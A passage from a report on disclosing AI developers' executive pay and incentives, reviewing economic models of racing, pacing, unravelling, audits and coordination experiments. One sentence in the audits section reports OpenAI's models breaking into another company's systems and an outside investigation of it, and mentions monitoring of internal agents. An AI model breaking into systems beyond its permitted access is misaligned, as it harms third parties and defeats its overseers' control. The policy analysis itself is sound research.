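A disclosure-only regulator could get closer to that assumption by requiring developers to file every amendment before it takes effect. It could also check what executives received against the published terms. The check would have to cover all of their pay, since a board could replace a lost growth bonus with a new grant of shares. The board could still change the contract openly, but the filing would give rivals a chance to respond.

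### Gaming a published formula

A contract can stay in force and still fail if the manager meets its terms without doing what the board wanted. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how American law schools have exploited the published formula behind the *U.S. News* rankings. Some cut the number of full-time students to raise their median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

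Ederer and colleagues model a manager who has two tasks and is the only one who knows which he finds easier. His employer wants him to work on both. If she pays equally for both, he does only the easier one. She could get him to do both by paying more for the harder one, but she doesn't know which it is. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't help, because a contract that pays extra for one task also attracts managers who find that task easier, and they will do only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of known, linear pay formulas can get both kinds of manager to work on both tasks.

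Their alternative is to leave the manager uncertain. The employer commits to choosing at random between two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and the manager doesn't learn which one applies until he has done the work. If he dislikes risk, he protects himself by working on both tasks. Suppose that the harder task takes 1.5 times as much effort per unit, and that each formula rewards only one task. With illustrative values for pay and risk aversion, he puts 0.44 into the easier task and 0.24 into the harder one. Under a known contract that rewarded both tasks equally and drew out the same total effort, he would put 0.80 into the easier task and nothing into the harder one.

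The employer has to pay the manager more to accept the gamble, so this opacity is not always worthwhile. A transparent contract is better if she knows which task he finds easier, if he doesn't mind risk much, or if she has little need for him to balance the tasks. Opacity works best when the manager only slightly prefers one task, or when he is very averse to risk and the employer can measure his performance accurately.

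The manager knows both formulas and the odds, but not which formula the draw picked. A developer could therefore publish the formulas and the odds and conceal only the result of the draw. A duty to disclose the exact weights in advance would rule the method out, because the manager could read the filing too.

### A handful of developers and one small agency

None of these models is about AI developers, so applying them to a few developers watched by one small agency requires inference. The basic result on strategic delegation probably carries over, since it is strongest when there are few competitors. Corona and Kim cite evidence from Bloomfield (2018) that some American firms turned to revenue-based pay after a disclosure rule. But the direction of the effect depends on whether a developer backs off or speeds up when a rival hurries, and a regulator will not learn this from pay contracts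 alone.

Strategic delegation also requires the people who write the contract to be somewhat independent of the person who works under it. Founders with as much voting power as Anthropic's may be able to influence their own contracts, which would then not firmly bind them. In that case, rivals may learn more from disclosure of who can amend the contract than from disclosure of the bonus.

The spillovers seem likely to occur among AI developers as well. If a developer pays its executives for good safety results, the executives have a reason to overstate those results, much as managers in Corona and Kim's model overstate earnings. A small agency that reads about such a bonus may send its few specialists to that developer and neglect the others. But frontier models resemble one another, so learning how one developer conceals problems may help the agency find them at the next. Which effect is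 larger would depend on the agency's staff and how much of its work it can reuse.

The welfare result should not be applied to frontier AI because it ignores harm to outsiders, which is the main reason for regulating the technology. If developers do more real safety work but also exaggerate more, the public could be better or worse off, depending on how far customers and governments act on the exaggerated results.

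An agency with only disclosure powers can probably impose only light penalties, mostly for false or missing filings. In Corona and Kim's model, lowering the penalties on owners and managers in the same proportion makes disclosure more likely to weaken the link between managers' pay and reported performance. At an AI developer, executives would get smaller bonuses for reported safety, so they would exaggerate less but also do less safety work. Outside critics who can damage the developer's reputation would have the opposite effect if the damage fell mainly on its executives.

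The agency can also limit how far developers steer its attention. Before reading their contracts, it could commit to a minimum number of checks on each developer's filings, and keep to that number whatever the contracts contain. In the model, disclosure has no effect on the inspector if it commits fully in this way. Rivals could still read the contracts and respond to them.

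## What models of AI competition imply for disclosure

A published safety bonus reassures a rival in a shared-risk market but emboldens it in a head-start market, so a regulator needs some idea of which kind of market frontier AI is. Several formal models of AI competition bear on this question, but none includes a duty to disclose incentives. Most vary what competitors know about each other's capabilities or how quickly they can see each other act, so their implications for incentive disclosure are mostly inferred.

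### When knowing a rival's capability raises the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more capability matters for winning, compared with lowering safety.

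Suppose two teams with e = 1 know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the laggard could win by choosing just under 0.5, which would give it almost a 50% chance of success instead of a certain payoff of zero. The leader therefore has to reduce its own safety to 0.3, where the laggard gains nothing by undercutting it. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Close races are very dangerous, since a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance of disaster when e = 1.

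Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, are more careful. A small cut in safety changes who wins only if the scores are almost level, but it adds risk every time the team wins. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the better chance of winning and the added risk balance at full safety. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the most risk.

The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for three illustrative cases:

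| Teams | e | µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about capabilities increases the danger, but they note an exception. When both enmity and µ are low, publishing every team's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own, as in the second row. Real developers know something about their own models, so the last two columns are probably the more relevant comparison for a disclosure duty. In that comparison, publication can raise the risk, lower it or hardly affect it.

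This doesn't directly count against disclosing incentives, because the incentive in the model is enmity, which every team knows from the start. In a natural extension, teams would have to guess each other's enmity, and the leader would choose its safety level based on what it learned about the laggard's. A leader ahead by 0.3 could choose a safety level of 0.6 if it learned that the laggard's enmity was 0.5, but would have to drop to 0.3 if it learned that the enmity was 1. Disclosure would then help or harm safety depending on the level of enmity it revealed.

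### How much a small lead is worth

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, so even a small lead is extremely valuable. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023; published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2024) relaxes this assumption. In its model, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system, and each chooses how much safety to give up for performance. The state with better performance is more likely to win but not certain to, and a parameter called decisiveness determines how much a lead improves its chances. A performance lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a 99% chance when it is 10.

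Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing capabilities leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. The first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high, so public information is usually safer than private information. As an example of the harm ignorance can do, they cite the Manhattan Project, which was driven partly by American uncertainty about Germany's progress. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

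It is unclear how decisive competition between AI developers is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers have to search through many uncertain ideas. Frontier models are partly iterations of earlier ones, which suggests that small leads matter. But Askell and colleagues' observation that late entrants often do better than pioneers suggests that small leads matter less.

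The effect of a large gap may also depend on enmity. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy technologies before learning to make them safe. In the model, a moderately adversarial laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of the work found that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. If so, a regulator would need to know developers' incentives to tell whether publishing their capabilities was safe.

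States racing for a weapon are an imperfect stand-in for companies. A developer that comes second can still sell its model, so enmity between developers is probably lower than between states. In Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., each side also chooses its safety level only once, whereas developers can watch each other and change course.

### When two firms can pace each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, allows such responses. Two firms continuously choose how fast to advance their capabilities, at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Racing means advancing at speed 1, and pacing means keeping level with safety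 research.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race from a point level with safety research. Fudenberg and Koh prove the following for strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
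- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of the circumstances is not.

In one example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. With a discount rate of 3, two firms that start level with safety research each get a payoff of 0.400 per unit of current profit if both pace, and 0.345 if both race. But a firm cannot get the better payoff on its own. If it has a small lead over a rival that always races, it gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by continuing to race.

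In this middle range, developers are in an assurance game, and learning that a rival's incentives favour pacing could move them to the better equilibrium. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both indicated preferences of this kind in January 2026, saying they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more from racing, so disclosure would only confirm that neither wants to slow down. The public might still want them to slow down, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits.

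Fudenberg and Koh find that patience never makes pacing harder to sustain and can make it easier. This gives rivals some reason to look at vesting schedules, because an executive whose shares vest over ten years has more to lose from a later disaster than one who receives a cash bonus at launch. However, the model does not include pay, and a developer's patience also depends on its investors and debts.

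The basic model assumes that each firm can see the other's capability. But developers use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a rival can see a new model. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival reacts. With the same parameters but a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety research, pacing is still worth 0.400. Secretly racing is worth 0.377 if the lag is 0.25 and 0.410 if the lag is 1 (the units of time are arbitrary). Pacing is sustainable only if the lag is no longer than about 0.61. If the hazard is 0.6, the lag can be no longer than about 0.09.

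They conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by having an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models, work inside the company. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues because firms use the information differently in the two models. In Armstrong's model, a team chooses its safety level only once, so all it learns from a rival's capability is how close the race is. Firms that keep adjusting their speed can also learn whether the rival is still pacing. Revealing capabilities is therefore more likely to help when developers already have some understanding about pacing that they can check.

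### Seeing a rival stop and trusting it to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology until each decides to stop for good. Advancing creates a risk of disaster, which disappears once both have stopped. The model separates transparency, which is how quickly a firm detects that its rival has stopped, from trust, which is how likely the firm thinks its rival is to be willing to stop at all.

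With instant detection and complete trust, the race cannot go beyond the point where a firm would stop if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level. Either firm can safely stop there, because the other will see that it has stopped and have no reason to continue. With slow detection, stopping first becomes less attractive, because the rival keeps gaining ground and creating risk until it notices. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes.

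To study trust, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops. In their numerical example, the technology is already so dangerous that two willing firms would do best to stop at once. If detection takes 2 units of time on average, their formulas give these results:

- If each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9%, both always race.
- If the chance is between about 9% and 17%, willing firms may either stop immediately or race forever.
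- If it is above about 17%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium for willing firms, because each would gain by stopping first.

These percentages are low because the example combines a very high hazard with a low discount rate. Even with instant detection, a firm will stop first only if it believes there is at least about a 5% chance that its rival is willing to stop.

Detecting a rival's stop somewhat faster can discourage firms from stopping, though a larger improvement can reverse this. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If detection takes 3 units of time on average, stopping together immediately is an equilibrium. At 1 unit, it isn't, because each firm would rather wait for confirmation that the other has stopped. At half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will follow quickly.

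Disclosure of incentives would mainly affect trust, while prompt disclosure of conduct would mainly affect transparency. This is an inference, since Fudenberg and Koh do not model pay or governance. But rivals might reasonably take a developer for the type that never stops if its executives earn most of their money from the next launch and its investors can replace a board that delays it. Evidence of the opposite incentives could raise trust enough for rivals to take the first step.

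Revealing a rival's type would probably do little harm in this model. A single firm that never stops makes disaster certain whatever the other firm does, so hiding its type would protect no one. In the earlier two-developer example, however, secrecy could lead two ordinary developers to invest because each hoped the other was committed. The risk from disclosure therefore depends on whether uncertainty leads developers to be careful when they otherwise wouldn't be.

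### Suppliers and their customers

Incentives can also matter between companies that are not rivals, such as a model provider and the firms that build on its model. In Tsoy's analysis, the provider negotiates fees separately with each firm and may underinvest in safety because it receives only part of the benefit through those fees. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

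Suppose the provider charges subscription fees, has half the bargaining power, and its safety data loses some of its value when firms apply the model to their own tasks. If the firms also do some safety training, then with illustrative parameters the provider collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's total profit. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they can't because they negotiate separately. Tsoy suggests that subsidising the provider could help.

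Disclosure alone would not solve this problem, because the provider in the model invests too little even though everyone already knows everyone else's costs and incentives. Publishing access contracts might help customers find each other and negotiate together, but that would be a change in how they bargain. The analysis leaves out catastrophes, so it reveals little about how rival developers would respond to one that affected them all.

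*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines a similar relationship between the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it. The developer chooses a safety level first, and the specialist can then raise it. They share the revenue, which grows with the final safety level. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

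In Laufer and colleagues' simplest example, the developer and the specialist split revenue equally. The developer raises safety to 0.25, and the specialist raises it further to 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.38, the developer can stop investing in safety because the specialist must reach that level alone. The developer saves more than its share of the lost revenue, so the final safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule for the specialist alone has this effect.

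Stronger rules that bind both companies can make both better off. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist has to reach 1, each company's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25, and the final safety level doubles. The companies would not reach this outcome without such rules, because the specialist moves last and would gain by investing less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device, which companies might even ask for.

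A disclosure duty does not set a minimum safety level, so it can provide this commitment only if it exposes developers to some penalty for breaking a promise. The backfiring result also suggests that if one company's safety work can replace another's, revealing the first company's commitment to safety gives the second a reason to do less. This would not happen between rivals who could avoid a shared accident only if all of them invested, as in the two-developer example. But it could easily happen between a model developer and a cloud provider or customer that checks the model again.

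### Commitments, leads and weaknesses

A regulator should therefore distinguish between information about a developer's commitment to safety and information about its position in the race. Evidence of commitment includes a bonus that executives lose if the company skips a safety test, and a board's power to delay a release. Rivals can use this evidence to predict what the developer is likely to do if they are careful, which can help in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma or a head-start market.

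Disclosure can also affect safety by revealing the size of a developer's lead. A developer that learns it is far ahead may feel able to spend more time on safety, while one that learns its lead is tiny may cut corners. Information about a weakness, such as a failed training run or a shortage of computing power, could reassure rivals that they need not hurry, as knowledge of Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb might have done during the Second World War. But it could also tempt a rival to race for a decisive lead, or push the struggling developer to take more risks because everyone knows it is behind.

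A document that shows a developer's incentives can also reveal its technical goals and computing resources. A bonus for passing a capability test by June shows that executives gain from speed, but it also reveals to competitors what the developer hopes to achieve and when. Anthropic's cloud contracts show how much revenue the company needs, but they also indicate how much computing power it expects to have. A regulator could publish the share of executive pay that depends on launches or safety work and keep the technical milestones confidential. It could also disclose who has the power to delay a release, but not which model is next.

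Developers may also want to trade information about capabilities for something else. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The pact can enforce itself because each side benefits from continuing it. A blanket duty to publish discoveries would weaken such a bargain, because the laggard would get the information without giving up the technology. Publishing the terms of the pact would not have this drawback.

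### Could disclosure help developers collude?

Published plans might help developers restrict competition as well as risk. Fershtman and Judd's model of price competition showed that visible pay contracts can lead rivals to charge more. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once either stops pacing. A cartel can use the same kind of threat to keep prices high, and both arrangements depend on detecting cheating quickly. Fudenberg and Koh also note that critics of government intervention fear it would mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits.

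Collusion could reduce safety investment too. Tsoy finds that competing downstream firms invest more in safety than they would if they chose their investments to maximise joint profit. A safer product lowers a firm's costs and wins business from its rivals, but firms maximising joint profit would ignore business that moves between them. Suppose accident costs are inversely proportional to the amount of safety data, and the firms' products are close substitutes, with a substitutability of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two firms coordinating for profit would then aim for about 23% less safety data than two competing firms. With five firms, the difference would be about 48%.

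Supporters of disclosure can reply that developers don't need to coordinate on prices or output to coordinate on safety. A filing can describe a safety bonus, a testing budget or a board's veto without mentioning customers, prices or sales targets. But revenue targets and exclusive contracts also help rivals work out how much a head start is worth, and therefore which strategic game they are in. Those details would be among the most useful to a cartel, so a regulator would do better to read them in confidence and publish only its general findings.

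When a safety investment takes the form of a delay, safety is harder to separate from output, because the delay also keeps a product from customers. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the firms slow down only because of the risk. The model assumes that both firms' profits rise when they advance together (α > β), so they would race if the technology were harmless. If advancing together instead reduced both firms' profits (β > α), they would want to slow down together even without any danger. An outsider could not distinguish that slowdown from a safety pause from release dates alone. A regulator could ask each developer to state what safety work a delay is for, and later publish whether the developer did it.

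## Why developers withhold information, and what makes disclosure truthful

In a shared-risk market, a developer that pays its executives for safety wants its rivals to know, so it has a reason to publish its contracts even if no law requires it. According to a classic argument in economics, once the most safety-minded developer publishes, nearly all the others will follow.

### The unravelling argument

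Suppose five developers tie different shares of executive pay to safety: 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and nothing. Each developer wants outsiders to think its share is high. It can publish the true figure or stay silent, but it can't lie.

If all five stay silent, outsiders can only assume the average, which is 20%, so the developer at 40% gains by publishing. The average among the other four is 15%, so the developer at 30% publishes too. That lowers the average to 10%, and the developer at 20% publishes. The last two now average 5%, so the developer at 10% publishes as well. Only the developer with no safety pay stays silent, and outsiders can infer from its silence that it has none.

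*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) makes the argument with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller doesn't say how many are inside, buyers should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have said "at least three". The reasoning holds even if the seller is a monopolist. Grossman assumes that sellers tell the truth and that buyers can check their claims at negligible cost. Under those conditions, a law against lying makes a duty to disclose unnecessary.

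*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a "persuasion game", in which an interested party, such as a regulated firm, chooses what evidence to show a decision-maker, such as its regulator. The regulator responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes the worst about anything the firm leaves out. But the result requires communication to be free and the regulator to notice when the firm withholds something. In effect, the firm must be able to prove that it has reported everything it knows.

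### Why silence can stay ambiguous

Disclosure may be costly. Suppose publishing costs each of the five developers the equivalent of 12 percentage points in outsiders' estimation. The developers at 40% and 30% still publish. The developer at 20% would be left with the equivalent of 8% if it published, but outsiders would put it at 10%, the average of the three weakest, if it didn't. It therefore stays silent, and outsiders can't tell it from the other two.

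The cost can include harm from competitors, as in a 1983 model by the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia. An AI developer, for example, might lose staff to rivals or reveal a launch date. However, *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) finds that such costs do not always stop unravelling, because silence becomes too damaging if the worst possibility is bad enough. If the developer with no safety pay were replaced by one whose executives earn so much from rushing that outsiders rate it at −100, all four of the others would publish despite the cost.

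Outsiders may not know how costly disclosure is for a particular firm. Silence about an investor agreement could mean that the terms are bad, or only that it has a strict confidentiality clause. Bertomeu and colleagues tested their model on company managers' earnings forecasts and estimated that disclosure costs are high on average and vary widely. Managers also published a good deal of bad news, which would not happen in the standard models, where the cost is known and fixed.

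Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when publishing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. The explanation later economists took from his work is that outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a firm has anything to reveal. In the example of the original five developers, with no disclosure costs, this uncertainty arises if five more developers join whose boards award bonuses at their own discretion. These five have no bonus plan to publish, and outsiders put them at the average of 20%. The developers at 10% and zero now benefit from staying silent, because outsiders rate every silent developer at about 16%, the average of all seven.

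This problem is probably smaller for a chief executive's contract, which outsiders know must exist, than for a side agreement with an investor, which may not exist. It is also serious for test results. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller who knows his product is poor says nothing, and buyers mistake him for a seller whose tests were inconclusive.

Unravelling can also fail when the audience can use the information against whoever discloses it. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) points out that a buyer who proves how much she values a product gives the seller a reason to charge that much. Similarly, in a head-start market, a developer that proves it has a safety bonus encourages its rival to rush. It would prefer rivals to think it aggressive and the public to think it careful. Assuming the worst about a silent developer is then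 a poor rule for outsiders, because the developer might be hiding a growth bonus from the public or a safety bonus from its rivals.

Readers have limited attention. Milgrom finds that if they can absorb only a few of the available facts, there is an equilibrium in which the interested party reports the most favourable ones. A small agency can avoid this by choosing which facts developers must report and requiring them all to fill in the same form.

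### Publishing only if others do

Conditional disclosure can assure a developer that it will not be the only one to publish. Each party gives an administrator a signed statement, and the administrator publishes the statements only once enough parties have signed.

In *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, Cashman (2026) models a conditional disclosure contract for individuals who hold a controversial opinion, such as professors who would sign a critical letter only if 200 colleagues did. If too few sign, nobody learns who did. He compares this contract with open expression, in which people speak under their own names, however few they are.

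Some people, whom Cashman calls the vanguard, take part under either system. The others would like to speak but fear retaliation, for example from an employer. Retaliation harms each person less as the group grows. The number of people of each kind depends on how favourable conditions are. Each person has a slightly inaccurate impression of those conditions and must guess what everyone else will do.

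In the paper's example, a number s between 0 and 1 represents conditions. The vanguard makes up 0.1 + 0.6s of the population, and the vanguard and all other potential supporters together make up 0.2 + 0.8s. Speaking publicly is worth 0.4 to each person. Exposure reduces a person's payoff by 1 minus the share of the population that speaks. Signing the contract reduces it by 0.02, and the administrator publishes once 60% of the population has signed.

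When people's impressions are almost exact, someone on the borderline between joining and staying out considers every level of participation equally likely, from the vanguard alone to all potential supporters. Under open expression, the average group size is 0.15 + 0.7s, so the expected payoff from speaking is 0.4 − (0.85 − 0.7s), or 0.7s − 0.45. The payoff is zero at s = 0.643, and people outside the vanguard speak only if conditions are better than that.

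At s = 0.643, the contract leads to publication at half of the possible participation levels. The average group at those levels is about 66% of the population, so exposure costs 0.34 and each signer gains about 0.057 if publication happens. Since the chance of publication is one-half, the expected gain is 0.029, which is more than the signing cost of 0.02. People would therefore also sign in slightly worse conditions, and the cutoff falls to 0.618.

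The two cutoffs are close together, but the contract makes a large difference when s falls between them. At s = 0.63, only the vanguard, about 48% of the population, would speak openly, but about 70% would sign the contract.

The contract's advantage depends heavily on whether signers trust the administrator. Under Cashman's formula for an administrator who might secretly work for the other side, the contract in this example loses its advantage once signers put the chance of a leak above about 1.6%. It also does worse than open expression if a larger group gives no extra protection, if the vanguard is large enough to trigger publication by itself, or if the administrator publishes lists that fall short of the threshold.

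A developer that discloses mainly fears losing staff or customers to rivals that kept quiet. For the model to describe firms, that loss would have to shrink as more rivals publish, which is plausible because a rival that reveals its own pay terms is exposed to poaching too. The model would also have to include which rivals sign, not just how many, since a developer would care whether its closest competitor was among them.

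The model also assumes a very large population, in which no single person's signature matters. With three or four developers, the threshold might have to be all of them. A single refusal would then keep everything secret, and no vanguard could reach the threshold alone, which the argument requires to be possible in favourable conditions. Failure would also reveal more than in a large population, because a developer that signed and saw nothing published would know that at least one of its two or three rivals had refused. That is discouraging in an assurance game. Finally, someone would have to check that a developer's contracts were genuine and complete, whereas an opinion needs only a signature.

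A regulator whose disclosure duty covers every developer can set one filing date and publish everything together, so it does not need a conditional contract. The contract would be more useful for information the law does not cover, or for developers outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

### When hiding pays

A legal duty to disclose makes withholding information an offence, but some developers may still do it. A developer that cares only about money will comply if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than what it would gain by hiding the information.

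Suppose the law caps the penalty for concealment at $1 million and the regulator detects half of all cases. The expected penalty is 0.5 × $1 million = $500,000, which deters only concealment worth less than that. A developer with a secret worth $2 million would keep it even if detection were certain. At a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $4 million to make disclosure worthwhile. A developer with cloud bills as large as Anthropic's could easily have secrets worth more than $2 million.

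If discovery also wipes out the developer's gain, the limit in the example rises from $500,000 to $1 million, because the developer keeps the gain only when nobody catches it. Discovery could have this effect if the hidden fact matters only while it stays hidden. But if the secret lets a developer launch first and win customers who find it hard to switch, later exposure may not undo the advantage.

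A developer caught hiding information can also lose trust, which sometimes hurts it more than the penalty does. But the penalty may not fall on the people who decided to hide the information. If the company pays the fine and the chief executive keeps a $3 million bonus, the fine gives the executive little reason to be honest.

### Audits and who pays for them

Audits raise the chance of detection if auditors can see enough. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. A developer that refused a request would have to tell the evaluator why. It could redact sensitive details from the evaluator's report, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. The evaluator would tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions.

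The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised assessments of this kind, but early attempts were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems, but could not query the model involved. Both assessments examined conduct, and incentives might be easier to check in some ways, because an auditor can compare a published bonus plan with payroll and share records. However, an auditor cannot check an oral promise this way, because it leaves no record.

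Auditors have incentives of their own. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A bill in Congress and a pilot scheme in Connecticut rely on licensed private verifiers. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under such schemes developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier known for strictness could lose clients. If an auditor would find a hidden agreement 90% of the time but report only half of what it found, the chance of detection would be 45%, lower than in the original example.

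Even Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which supports private verification, accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than mandatory checks. A regulator that can only require disclosure could at least make developers publish what they pay their auditors, what other work the auditors do for them, and why they dismissed any auditor.

LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* observes that insurers cannot tell whether their customers have the safeguards they claim. Insurers would therefore need auditors too, although those auditors would answer to the insurer. Brundage similarly suggests that large companies might demand audits of the models they buy (Fortune, 2026).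 The developer would still control what any of these auditors could see.

### Whistleblowers, sworn statements and higher penalties

Employees can reveal things that an auditor would not know to ask about, such as an unwritten promise to investors. But they risk their careers by speaking up, and at a company like Anthropic they may hold stock options that would lose value in a scandal. If only a few people know about an executive's private deal, the company could easily guess who reported it.

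Cashman's model applies more directly to these employees than to their employers. A regulator could hold their reports and release them under the employees' names only when enough had signed. People who had already gone public would form the vanguard. However, waiting for more signatures could delay the information until after rivals had made their decisions. Cashman also warns that the model does not fit cases where a single report is enough or where only the first person to report gets a reward. Such a reward might produce a report sooner, but would give other employees less reason to join.

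Requiring sworn statements makes it harder to hide information by staying silent. If a chief executive must swear that a filing lists every agreement affecting her pay, she has to lie to hide one, rather than stay silent like someone with nothing to report. The law can also make her personally liable, so that the penalty falls on the person who gains from hiding the agreement. But an oath doesn't help anyone find the missing agreement, and an executive can still claim that she didn't know about it or that it fell outside the form's definition of pay.

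Higher penalties are the simplest remedy in theory, since doubling the penalty deters concealment worth twice as much. But a regulator with only disclosure powers would normally need the legislature to raise the maximum, and a company can't pay more than it has. Heavy penalties for incomplete filings may also encourage boards to avoid putting their understandings in writing, which would make concealment harder to detect. If raising the penalty from $1 million to $10 million reduced the chance of detection from 50% to 10% in this way, it would deter concealment worth up to $1 million, only twice the $500,000 deterred before.

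## Laboratory experiments on coordination, racing and disclosure

The case for disclosure depends on what people expect of each other. In the two-developer example, the outcome depended on whether developers expected an ordinary rival to hold back, and the unravelling argument holds only if outsiders assume the worst about those who stay silent. Economists can test such expectations by paying volunteers to play a game and changing one feature at a time. None of the experiments below used AI developers as subjects, and only those on conflicts of interest varied whether people could see someone else's incentives.

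### Raising everyone's incentives at once

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, analysed 58 groups of four students in Barcelona and Cleveland to study how groups escape a bad equilibrium. In each of 30 rounds, every member chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Each earned 200 points, minus 5 for every hour of their own effort, plus a bonus rate multiplied by the lowest effort in the group. Economists call this a weak-link game because one member's low effort can waste everyone else's work. It resembles the case in which an accident happens unless every developer invests.

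At a bonus rate of 6, members earn 240 points each if all four choose 40 hours and 200 each if all choose zero. But a member who chooses 40 while someone else chooses zero earns nothing. Moving from zero to 10 hours subtracts 50 points from a member's earnings and adds 60 only if the other three also move, so it raises expected earnings only if the chance of that is above five in six.

The students were fairly hopeful at first, averaging about 21 hours of effort in the first round. By the tenth round the average was about 8 hours, and the lowest effort was zero in 45 of the 58 groups. This gives some support to economists who plan for the pessimistic equilibrium, although these groups became pessimistic through experience. Group size also mattered in earlier experiments that Brandts and Cooper cite, where pairs almost always reached the best outcome and all seven groups of 14 to 16 people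 ended at the worst.

After round 10, Brandts and Cooper raised the bonus rate from 6 to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 groups and left it unchanged in the other ten. Ten rounds later, the lowest effort had risen in 33 of the 48 groups, while the average in the ten comparison groups had hardly changed. Larger increases did no better than smaller ones, as Brandts and Cooper's 2006 article in the *American Economic Review* also reports. Among groups that had been stuck at zero, all four members reached 40 hours in 7 of 24 groups with the largest increase and in 8 of 14 with either of the smaller ones.

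Brandts and Cooper think the bonus increase worked mainly as a cue to move together, and that its size probably mattered less than the fact that everyone knew everyone had received it. This is encouraging for a regulator that cannot offer large rewards but can show all developers at once that incentives have changed. However, every increase was public. Giving each member the increase privately would have shown how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from knowing about the others' bonuses.

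Brandts and Cooper later cut the bonus rate from 14 to 10 or 6 in 19 groups, and the improvement often lasted. In ten of the groups, the lowest effort was the same nine rounds later, although in a few of those ten it had never risen above zero. A temporary incentive might therefore have a lasting effect on developers, provided that they first reach the better equilibrium.

### Seeing the others' effort

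*Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004; journal version 2006) reports a companion experiment that varied what group members learned about each other. In it, 39 groups of four students again played for 30 rounds. After each round, members saw all four effort levels under full feedback but only the lowest under limited feedback. Everyone knew the bonus rate, which was the same for all members, so incentives were public in both conditions and only the visibility of actions differed.

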